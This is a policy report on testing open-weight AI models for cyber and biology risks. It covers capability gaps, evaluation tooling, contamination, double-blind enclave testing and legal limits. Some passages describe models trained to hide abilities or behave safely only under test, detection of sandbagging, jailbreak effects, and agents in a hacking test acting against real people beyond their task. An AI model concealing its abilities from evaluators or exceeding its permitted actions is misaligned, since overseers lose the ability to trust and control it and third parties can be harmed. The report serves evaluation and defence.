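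A final score can't show whether a model got stuck or ran out of tokens. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* plots each model's progress against the tokens it had used, up to 100 million per run. On one simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack and then stalled. When progress levels off like this, a larger token budget would probably have helped little.

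### Which safeguards are on

For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of three closed models (GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8) with their system-level safeguards switched off. It left every model's trained refusals in place, including GLM-5.2's, and did not test any version with them removed.

Testing the closed models without their filters is a fair way to compare abilities. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home has no filter around it, and filters would make the closed models look weaker than they are. But the method can't show the most that GLM-5.2 could do for an attacker, because it scores a refusal the same as a failure.

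Refusals probably hid very little of GLM-5.2's hacking ability. CAISI separately gave the model ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, with up to 300 turns each, and it never refused. It did refuse most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but an attacker can apparently get the help by leaving the purpose out.

The evidence is less clear in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. Its results therefore can't show how useful a version without refusals would be to someone trying to make a weapon.

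CAISI also tried jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. In both fields, the jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers. A tester who counted only refusals could have recorded a vague, useless answer as a successful attack.

For these safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed models with the filters the public gets and ran GLM-5.2 with no added filters. It describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the open models, since it tried only prompting.

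### Shared software

Much of the work of building a test is the same whatever the subject. In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a free framework for setting up tests, running them on different models, scoring the answers and keeping detailed logs. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and CAISI has used it to run agent tests. This shared use should make it easier for the UK and US governments to compare methods when they work together. They did so in July 2026 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

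Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. It wrote in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that converting its tests for partners who used other software had been "quite painful". A partnership of universities, companies and agencies would face that problem repeatedly.

Besides a framework, testers need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to outside models, and enough computing power to host the largest open models. UK AISI has published a playbook on how it built these systems, with links to its code where that is public, so a new laboratory could copy the parts it lacks.

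Inspect's companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe their first eight months of maintaining it. They checked new tests by running leading models on some of the questions and requiring the scores to come within 5% of the published results. Larger differences were fairly common, because the tests' creators often hadn't published settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

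Volunteers often used only 10 to 20% of the questions or stopped at $100. This saves money but makes the 5% rule hard to apply. If a model's true score is 70%, its result on 100 random questions will be off by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time by chance. It takes about 320 questions to reduce such false alarms to one run in 20.

Abbas and colleagues also recommend comparing two models question by question. Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions, and one gets 140 right and the other 128. If testers treat the scores as unrelated, the difference is 6 percentage points with a margin of error of 9, so it could easily be luck. But if the models did equally well on 180 of the questions, and the higher-scoring model did better on 16 of the remaining 20, the margin shrinks to about 4 points and the difference is probably real. This comparison requires no extra testing, provided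 that the testers have kept the individual answers.

The collection became too big to maintain in one place. Since May 8, 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, contributors have had to keep new tests in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to them. A change to one test can no longer break another, and sharing a test is easier. But a test can now be listed without passing most quality checks, so partners should record the exact version of any test they take from the register and check it themselves.

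Common software can also spread mistakes, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, because an error in a widely used test affects everyone who runs it. If two laboratories get the same result from the same faulty code, their agreement does not confirm the result. For a few important findings, the partners should ask one laboratory to write the test again from its description.

### A common format for results

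*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard format for reporting scores and a public database to hold them. It gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model that scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test when two testers ran it with different software.

Each record in the format has fields for who ran the test, whether they worked for the developer, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how to read the score. Testers can attach a second file with every question and answer. Programs automatically convert results from Inspect and two other frameworks. Once the database accepts a record, nobody can quietly overwrite it, and if two scores conflict, both remain visible.

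IBM counts about 230,000 results in the database. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that repeating the tests could cost up to $370,000, excluding agent tests, which are much more expensive. Small groups could therefore save a lot of money by reusing results.

But many of the records lack details that testers of open models need. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the results had no information about the platform that ran the model. gpt-oss-120b scored differently on different hosts, so a result without this information may be impossible to reproduce.

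Researchers who keep the individual answers can find mistakes that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests and compared the answers with the official records. On one test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero. When the researchers ran Pythia themselves, it did produce answers, though few were right. Anyone who saw only the official total would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task at all.

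The format also helps when comparing quantized copies with the original model. Researchers often measure the damage from compression with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The same run of Llama-2-7B gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Someone who compared the original's per-token score with a compressed copy's per-word score could mistake this difference in calculation for damage from compression.

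Every Eval Ever depends on what contributors choose to report, and they can leave fields blank. A partnership could be stricter with its own members and refuse any result for a variant unless the submission identified the exact file, parent model, precision, scaffold and token limit.

### Item response theory

Partners who test hundreds of models end up with a large grid of passes and failures. If the models took different tests, their average scores aren't directly comparable, just as a student who scores 80% on an easy exam may know less than one who scores 60% on a hard exam. Item response theory, developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together.

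CAISI uses the simplest version, in which one number stands for a model's ability and another for a task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance rises toward 100% as the model gets better and falls toward 0% as the task gets harder.

Nobody knows the models' abilities or the tasks' difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that make the actual passes and failures most probable. Tasks that only the strongest models solve get high difficulty estimates, and models that solve many of those tasks get high ability estimates. Two models that took different tests can still be placed on the same scale if enough other models took both tests.

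The results are easiest to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A model with a 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1. Adding 400 points makes them 10 to 1, or ten successes for every failure, which is a 91% chance. The same 400 points have a different effect on the percentage when the starting point is different:

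| Chance before | Odds before | Odds with 400 more points | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 99% |

The formula assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models and rejected it for all eight. Within each benchmark, some questions separated the models about ten times as sharply as others.

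This may not matter much for ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that a version of the formula with a separate sharpness for each task fitted the data better, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with those from the simple version. But every agent in that analysis had been tested on the same 500 tasks. CAISI has to link models that took different sets of tests, so errors in the formula could matter more.

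Another assumption is that a single ability explains performance on every test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor accounted for only 47% of the differences between models in safety behavior, while three accounted for 77%. A model can be truthful without being strict about refusing requests. Partners should therefore be wary of any single "safety score", and CAISI is right to fit a separate scale for hacking.

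The small number of models is also a weakness. Human exams have thousands of candidates, whereas CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when there are few models or when abilities are unevenly distributed. Bulut cites their warning that 30 models are too few to estimate the properties of individual tasks well. It helps that CAISI's formula has fewer quantities to estimate than most, but the partners should still simulate data from their own fitted scale and check that they can recover the values used to generate it.

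### Measuring the gap in months

UK AISI compares an open model with closed ones by looking for a closed model that did about as well on the same tasks, then counting the months between the two release dates. It does not use a statistical scale for this comparison.

Its shorter hacking tests consist of 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

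UK AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. The institute based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on both kinds of test.

DeepSeek V4 Pro falls outside that range. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when new. The estimate is best understood as the lag of the strongest open model.

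UK AISI considers the results from the ranges weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also had no defenders who might notice an attack. The institute's estimate, which covers only hacking, is probably slightly too low for the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

Counting in months also has a problem, because developers make more progress in some months than in others. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, so a five-month lag that spans that April is a bigger difference in ability than one that ended in March.

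In December, UK AISI reported that the gap had "broadly held". The release date can also be ambiguous. Kimi K3.1 Pro lags Mythos 5 by about four months counting from its launch on Moonshot's servers, and five counting from the release of its weights. The later date is the relevant one for defenders worried about people running the model without supervision.

CAISI's separate tests support part of the British finding. On its hacking scale, GLM-5.2 was also closest to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Across all subjects, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

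### Public and non-public tests

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which inflates the model's score. Anyone can download a public test, so its questions may end up in training data even if the developer never meant to cheat. CAISI therefore also uses PortBench, an unpublished test that it wrote, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language.

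| Test | Subject | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| ExploitBench | Hacking | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench | Software | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

The most natural comparison is between the two software tests, where GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by less than 6 points on the public one and by 36 points on PortBench. This is the pattern one would expect if GLM-5.2 had been trained on the public problems.

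The comparison with Opus 4.8 gives less reason to suspect contamination. GLM-5.2's deficit grows from 12 to 19 percentage points, but percentages exaggerate differences in the middle of the scale. In odds, Opus 4.8 led by a factor of about 2.2 on both tests, while GPT-5.5's lead grew from a factor of 1.4 to 5. These calculations are rough because CAISI scores PortBench by the share of checks a program passes. Still, the evidence for contamination depends heavily on which closed model GLM-5.2 is compared with, and GPT-5.5 may just be unusually good at rewriting programs.

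GLM-5.2 also did badly on some public tests, scoring only about half as much as GPT-5.5 on the two hacking tests. Any contamination there evidently didn't close the gap. It kept up on the science questions, which all the leading models answer almost entirely correctly, but fell behind on harder tasks whether or not they were public. Difficulty could therefore explain much of what looks like contamination. The closed models may also have seen public questions.

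A more direct check would be to write new problems in the style of SWE-bench Verified, using software bugs reported after GLM-5.2's release. If GLM-5.2's score fell much further on the new problems than other models' scores did, contamination would be the most likely explanation. Sequestered test data, meaning questions kept from developers and the public, would let the partners repeat this check for each new model.

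### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. Its overall ability was closest to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's scale, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. A 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

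DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at roughly 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Brand and Lambert (2026) objected to CAISI's method in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, from their newsletter on open models, arguing that three of the nine tests produced the large difference. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with item response theory. PortBench was private. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, CAISI calculated scores differently from the official leaderboard.

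CAISI's figures support the claim about the three tests. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on each, but beat it on four of the other six. CAISI weighted five subjects equally. CTF-Archive Diamond was the only hacking test that V4 Pro took, ARC-AGI-2 was the only reasoning test, and PortBench was one of two software tests, so the three tests made up half the weight of V4 Pro's result.

The result could still be right. The leading models all scored 90% or more on the three mathematics tests, so those tests couldn't reveal much difference between them. CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scoring departed from the leaderboard's, but it was the same for every model, so it shouldn't affect the comparison much. The incomplete hacking test is a more serious weakness, because CAISI partly estimated a score that carried a fifth of the weight.

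Brand and Lambert also criticized the simple scaffold, in which a model gets a command line and a fixed number of tokens. Developers train their models to work in richer scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and Brand and Lambert want testers to use each model's preferred one. They point out that programmers using AI moved Bun, a large piece of software, from one programming language to another, even though results on tests like PortBench suggest that models can't do such work. This is a good reason to distrust low scores as estimates of what models can do, but a weaker reason to think the gap between open and closed models is smaller, because better scaffolds would help closed models too.

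As an alternative, Brand and Lambert cite an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which the gap between open and closed models has mostly stayed between 3 and 7 months since DeepSeek's R1 model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this index also uses item response theory, so the disagreement with CAISI probably comes mainly from the choice of tests and how to weight them. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does. Lambert argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number hides which abilities the models have.

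CAISI doesn't appear to have answered these objections directly, though its original evaluation contains a partial defense. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it couldn't have picked those on which V4 Pro did badly. It also used the same scaffold and token limits for all models to keep the comparison fair. CAISI promised a fuller account of its method, but the GLM-5.2 assessment in July includes only a short appendix on this. That assessment still lists V4 Pro's estimated hacking score and leaves out ARC-AGI-2 without explanation.

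Eight months is a defensible estimate for CAISI's set of tests, but officials should hear other figures too. A partnership could publish the lag for each subject and recalculate the overall estimate leaving out one test at a time. If dropping one test changed the estimate from eight months to five, readers would know how much the estimate depended on that test.

### What the testing costs

The sampling plan for one large model family included 300 random variants. Suppose the partners run each of them ten times on a cyber range, using up to 100 million tokens per run. At developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimates that such a run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cost roughly $85. For 300 variants, the total depends enormously on the base model:

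GLM-5.2: 300 × 10 × $46 = $138,000

DeepSeek V4 Pro: 300 × 10 × $1.19 = $3,570

The actual cost would probably be higher, because advertised prices apply to the original model on its developer's servers, where thousands of customers share the hardware. For most variants, the partners would have to rent processors and load the weights themselves. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, so 300 complete copies at 8 bits per weight would take up 480,000 gigabytes.

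People's time also costs money. If somebody spends ten minutes reading the log of each run, 3,000 runs take 500 hours. Even ten runs per variant is a small sample, since a variant that fails all ten could still have a success rate as high as 26%.

Adaptive testing can reduce the sampling plan's short screening test to very few questions. A computer uses the answers so far to choose each question, picking one that the model has about a 50% chance of getting right, because much easier or harder questions reveal little. Under CAISI's formula, the information from a question is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance but less than 0.05 at 95%, so one question at 50% provides about as much information as five at 95%.

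Bulut found that ability estimates for agents based on 25 adaptively chosen tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with estimates based on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed about ten questions for several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%. Both methods rely on difficulty estimates from earlier runs of models on the full test, so someone must first pay for those runs.

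A fine-tuned variant may also break the pattern those estimates rely on, for example by solving hard questions in its specialty and failing easy ones elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such unlikely patterns to look for models that were hiding their usual behavior. When they instructed models to be extra cautious on only some questions, their method caught at least 80% of the cases. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary models. At that rate, 300 honest variants would produce about 30 false alarms, few enough for the partners to recheck.

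Suppose a screening test costs $5 per variant and selects 20 of the 300 variants for ten runs each on the range. For GLM-5.2, screening would cost $1,500 and the runs $9,200, a total of $10,700, which is less than a tenth of the cost of testing every variant. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the total would be $1,500 + $238 = $1,738, a saving of only about $1,800. Any screening test will miss some dangerous variants, so for a saving that small, the partners might as well run the full test on every variant and have software read the logs.

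The partners should screen variants with a short test first when there are many of them, the full test is expensive, and a check on a smaller group has shown that the short test predicts the full one. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on UK AISI's short hacking tasks and by almost seven on the range, so the two evidently measure somewhat different abilities. The partners should also run the full test on a few randomly chosen variants that were screened out, to find out what the screening misses. A major new base model should go straight to the full test, because ten runs of GLM-5.2 cost only $460 and thousands of variants may inherit whatever the testers find.

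## Protecting test questions, dangerous material and testers

Testing is of little use if the models were trained on the questions. The partners will also handle material that could be used to hurt people, such as a model retrained to be better at biology, and some tests carry legal risks for the staff who run them. A partnership therefore needs rules on who may access which questions, answers and models, and a clear understanding of what its testers may legally do.

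### Why some questions have to stay secret

Test questions often leak into models' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked questions in about half of the 31 models they checked. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that leaked questions inflate the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

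A developer who knew the questions could also cheat deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model to hide its abilities on a particular test, or to behave safely only there. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognized the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, and weakened the pollution controls the rest of the time. Volkswagen could hardly have done this without knowing the test procedure in detail.

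Every organization that holds the questions adds to the risk of a leak. If each of n members has the same chance p of leaking them in a year, and the members leak independently, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A partnership can have hundreds of members, but only a handful should hold its secret test questions. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five members, 39% with fifty and 94% with 280, the size the NIST consortium reached.

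The partners can limit the damage by giving each of those few members a different portion of the questions. A leak would then spoil only one portion, and the partners would know where to look for its source. They can also put a canary string, a unique run of random characters, in every file. A model that can complete the string has almost certainly trained on the file. Failing to complete it proves little, because someone who copies the questions can leave the string out. *Five Things*, a biosecurity newsletter, reports that SecureBio's published principles for testers include canary strings and question sets held in reserve (mattsbiodefense, 2026).

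Some questions should be public so that developers can practice and outsiders can judge the test. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, describes its safety test in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* The test has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. MLCommons also keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed.

### The advantage of open weights

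Testers usually reach a closed model through its developer's servers, where the developer could read every question. Some developers promise some customers not to keep records, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether testers can verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, for example, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one.

Testers can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the developer never sees the questions. Trask and colleagues describe this way of keeping questions private as "trivial". It is harder with a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because most testers would have to rent the hardware and trust its owner with the questions.

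Some downloaded models also come with their own code, which could send data out, so testers should inspect the code and disconnect the machine from the internet. They can't disconnect it when the test requires web access, and an agent that searches the web may then send parts of a secret question to a search company.

### NIST's tests on blind data

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers can't see (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task for models to do with it. They then learn how well leading models do the task. Model providers submit models and learn how their models compare with others on the same data.

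NIST keeps the data in a sequestered testbed, a closed computer environment that it runs as a neutral third party. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. But in its road map, NIST (2026) lists security sufficient for government data in that category as a feature of the finished program. A hospital or police force should therefore ask which protections already exist before submitting anything.

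All three initial tasks involve analyzing images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials and the scoring method for each:

| Task | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Help control quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that confine single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Help curate variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognize public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weighs missed events against false alarms |

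AITE started with results from one example model, which NIST lists as open source, and its evaluation period was scheduled to begin in August. NIST plans to expand the program to hundreds of tasks, test leading open-source models and publish a leaderboard. AITE accepts any model that fits its programming interface and rules, so a university might be able to submit a variant made by someone else.

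This is the closest thing NIST has to the shared environment that NAIAC recommended, because outsiders supply both the tests and the models. But the three tasks measure useful skills. A model's error rate on genome images doesn't show whether it would help someone make a pathogen, whether it refuses dangerous requests, or what it would do after someone removed its refusals. NIST also warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

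AITE's method could work for some risks. A child-safety charity could submit invented chat messages and ask which models recognize an adult grooming a child. Testing what a model would do for an attacker is harder because scoring a few numbers isn't enough. Somebody has to read dangerous answers and store altered models.

### A test in which neither side shows its material

Because NIST holds both the data and the models, all AITE participants must trust NIST. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to study methods that require less trust, using its PySyft software (CAISI, 2026). The research covers testing when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. CAISI expects it to inform voluntary standards.

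Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. P is the information that a party wants to hide, and R is the information that it needs from the other party. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

P(developer) ∩ R(tester) ≠ ∅ and P(tester) ∩ R(developer) ≠ ∅

Testers need to use a model whose weights the developer wants to keep secret. The developer wants assurance that the testers are keeping to the agreed limits, but the easiest way to get it is to watch the test, which would reveal questions the testers want to keep secret.

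The best-developed solution is a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and anyone can check the signature. Suppose a university has secret questions and a company has an unreleased model. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, they would test it as follows:

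1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs them. The university prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to use. Any change to that software would produce a different fingerprint.
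4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side supplies a fake version of its material, such as made-up questions in the right format, for the other to practice on.
5. Each side sends its real material and code to the enclave over an encrypted connection. It can black out secret parts of the code, but those parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
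6. Each side reads the visible code of the other and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined tried an earlier version of this in 2024, using the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the secret material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

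The first tests with real secrets followed in 2026, and Google announced them that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, on prompts from MLCommons' reserve. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

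The testers still had to trust Google a good deal. It supplied the model, the cloud computers and the service that checked the enclave's signature. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite with open-source parts, so nobody outside the company could inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The pilot is good evidence that the procedure works between organizations that broadly trust each other, but weaker evidence that it would stop a developer determined to see the questions. Using another company's cloud and an independent checking service would make the test more convincing.

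### When this helps with open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they are no longer secret, and most of the mutual privacy problem disappears. For an ordinary test of a published model, an enclave shared with the developer adds work without any benefit. It increases computing by less than 5%, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

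The method is useful before a release, while the weights are still secret. That period can be as short as the 12 days Moonshot had with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and two organizations could spend that long negotiating a contract. Partners who wanted to use so short a period would have to sign the agreement and approve most of the code in advance.

Private computation could also help testers check unpublished training data. They may want to know whether their secret questions appear in it, or how many documents about dangerous biology remain after filtering. Neither the testers nor the developer wants to hand over their material. An enclave could compare the two sets and report only the number of matches. Matches with test questions would be more direct evidence of contamination than any pattern in the scores.

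Testers who rent hardware to run a published model can use an enclave to hide their questions from the hardware's owner. They supply both the model and the questions, so no second party has to approve anything. But the Google pilot ran on a single H100 processor, while Kimi K3.1 Pro needs dozens. Trask and colleagues list enclaves spread over many processors as future work, so their pilot doesn't yet cover the open models that testers are most likely to run on rented machines.

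Using a trusted intermediary that sees both sides' material is often simpler. Bucknall and colleagues list this as a possible solution but warn that developers may be unwilling to give up control and that the intermediary must be unbiased. A partnership's host could be the intermediary if members trusted it.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for outside testers of closed models. At the lowest, testers can only send requests and read the answers. At the highest, they can examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it. Everyone has the highest level of access to an open-weight model from the day of its release, so a partnership needs to control access to the questions, the answers and any models that its own testers alter. It could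 use these levels:

| Level | Example | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | Who gets altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Practice questions on general safety | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, if the variant is already public |
| Restricted | Secret software problems; searches for volunteers' home addresses | Named staff at a few members | The same staff; everyone else sees scores | Named staff at members that need them |
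| Hazardous | Weapons-related biology; working attacks on real software | A small vetted team | The same team; other members see a summary | The same team, on isolated machines |

The most dangerous part of a test should determine its level of protection. A harmless-looking question can draw out a dangerous answer, and an altered model can be more dangerous than both. For altered models, the level should depend mainly on what the testers added. Thousands of models without safeguards are already public, so a small model that merely no longer refuses requests rarely needs close guarding. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained to be better at biology research needs closer guarding because an attacker would need money and skill to reproduce it. The team should keep such a model on one isolated system and delete it after checking the results.

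Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards from other industries that would suit the restricted and hazardous levels. These include accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and document rooms that visitors can use only on site. Staff also get access only to what their job requires. Someone who maintains the processors, for example, does not need to read the biology answers.

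### Scoring dangerous answers without a full answer key

The design of a test can limit the dangerous material it creates. For example, CAISI scores answers to its private biology questions for compliance and detail, not accuracy. CAISI doesn't explain this choice, but one benefit is that nobody has to write a complete set of correct answers, which would amount to a manual for people who want to cause harm.

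CAISI measured how detailed the answers to its hacking questions were by counting the relevant keywords in each one. A list of keywords can still be sensitive, but is much less useful to an attacker than a worked solution. Software can also check answers against the list, so fewer people have to read them.

The drawback is that a model can score highly by giving a long, confident and wrong answer. This matters a great deal in a test of dangerous ability, but little in a test of safeguards, which a model fails just by trying to help.

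A partnership could use both kinds of scoring, with software scoring every answer for compliance and detail at the restricted level. A vetted team would then check a random sample of the detailed answers for accuracy, using its own knowledge and keeping no written answer key. If 40 of 50 sampled answers were right, the share of all detailed answers that were right would probably be between 66% and 90%. That is precise enough to distinguish a model whose detailed answers are mostly right from one whose detailed answers are mostly wrong.

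### What testers may legally do

Some open-weight model licenses restrict the tests that matter most. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard license that lets people modify the model freely. But Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures, which is what a tampering evaluation does. A developer that wants outsiders to test its model could add one sentence permitting such tests, and a partnership could require every developer that joins to do so.

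Laws against hacking rarely affect someone who attacks a model on their own computer, because they have permission to use the machine. But an agent with internet access can reach other people's machines. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. On October 1 the institute said it could resume most of its work.

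It is unclear how far testers are legally responsible when an agent does something nobody asked it to do. But some offenses under Britain's Computer Misuse Act cover recklessness as well as intent, and testers who give an agent open internet access after this incident will struggle to argue that they couldn't have foreseen the danger. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, offers ten voluntary practices for such incidents. They include securing the monitoring tools, keeping evidence, and checking that containment works before restarting an agent. A small laboratory could adopt these practices as its minimum standard, which would give it a record of reasonable care.

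Export controls can affect international partnerships. American rules generally exempt published technology, so a model that anyone can download is fairly easy to share, but a secret test set doesn't qualify. If the test set contains controlled technical details about a pathogen or weapon, showing it to a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States. The partners should agree on the nationalities and locations of the vetted team's members before anyone writes the questions.

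The law is strictest on sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, and testing a model is generally not a defense in the United States or Britain. In November 2025 the British government introduced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would create a narrow exception, allowing ministers to authorize AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. It would protect only the organizations that ministers name, under the conditions they set. A British university could not rely on a partner's authorization, and no British authorization would protect an American laboratory. Partners without authorization should leave this test to authorized bodies and ask them only for the result.

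Several proposals would protect good-faith researchers more generally. Bucknall and colleagues describe a legal safe harbor that lets testers break a company's usual terms of use without being punished. In the United States, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it was written for people who look for security flaws, so it doesn't suit tests for bias or dangerous knowledge well. In 2024 the US government declined to exempt research on generative AI from the copyright rules against bypassing digital locks. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at changing the Computer Misuse Act to protect security researchers.

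Developers that join a partnership could promise not to sue anyone who follows the testing rules, and the host could pay the legal costs of testers at small organizations. Developers outside the partnership could still sue, and testers could still be prosecuted if a test broke the law, so the partners need a lawyer to review each new kind of test.

### Signs that the protection has failed

The clearest sign of a leak is that scores rise on old secret questions but not on new ones. Suppose earlier models scored about 60% on a set of 200 questions. A new model scores 75% on that set but only 62% on 200 new questions. The 13-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 9 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

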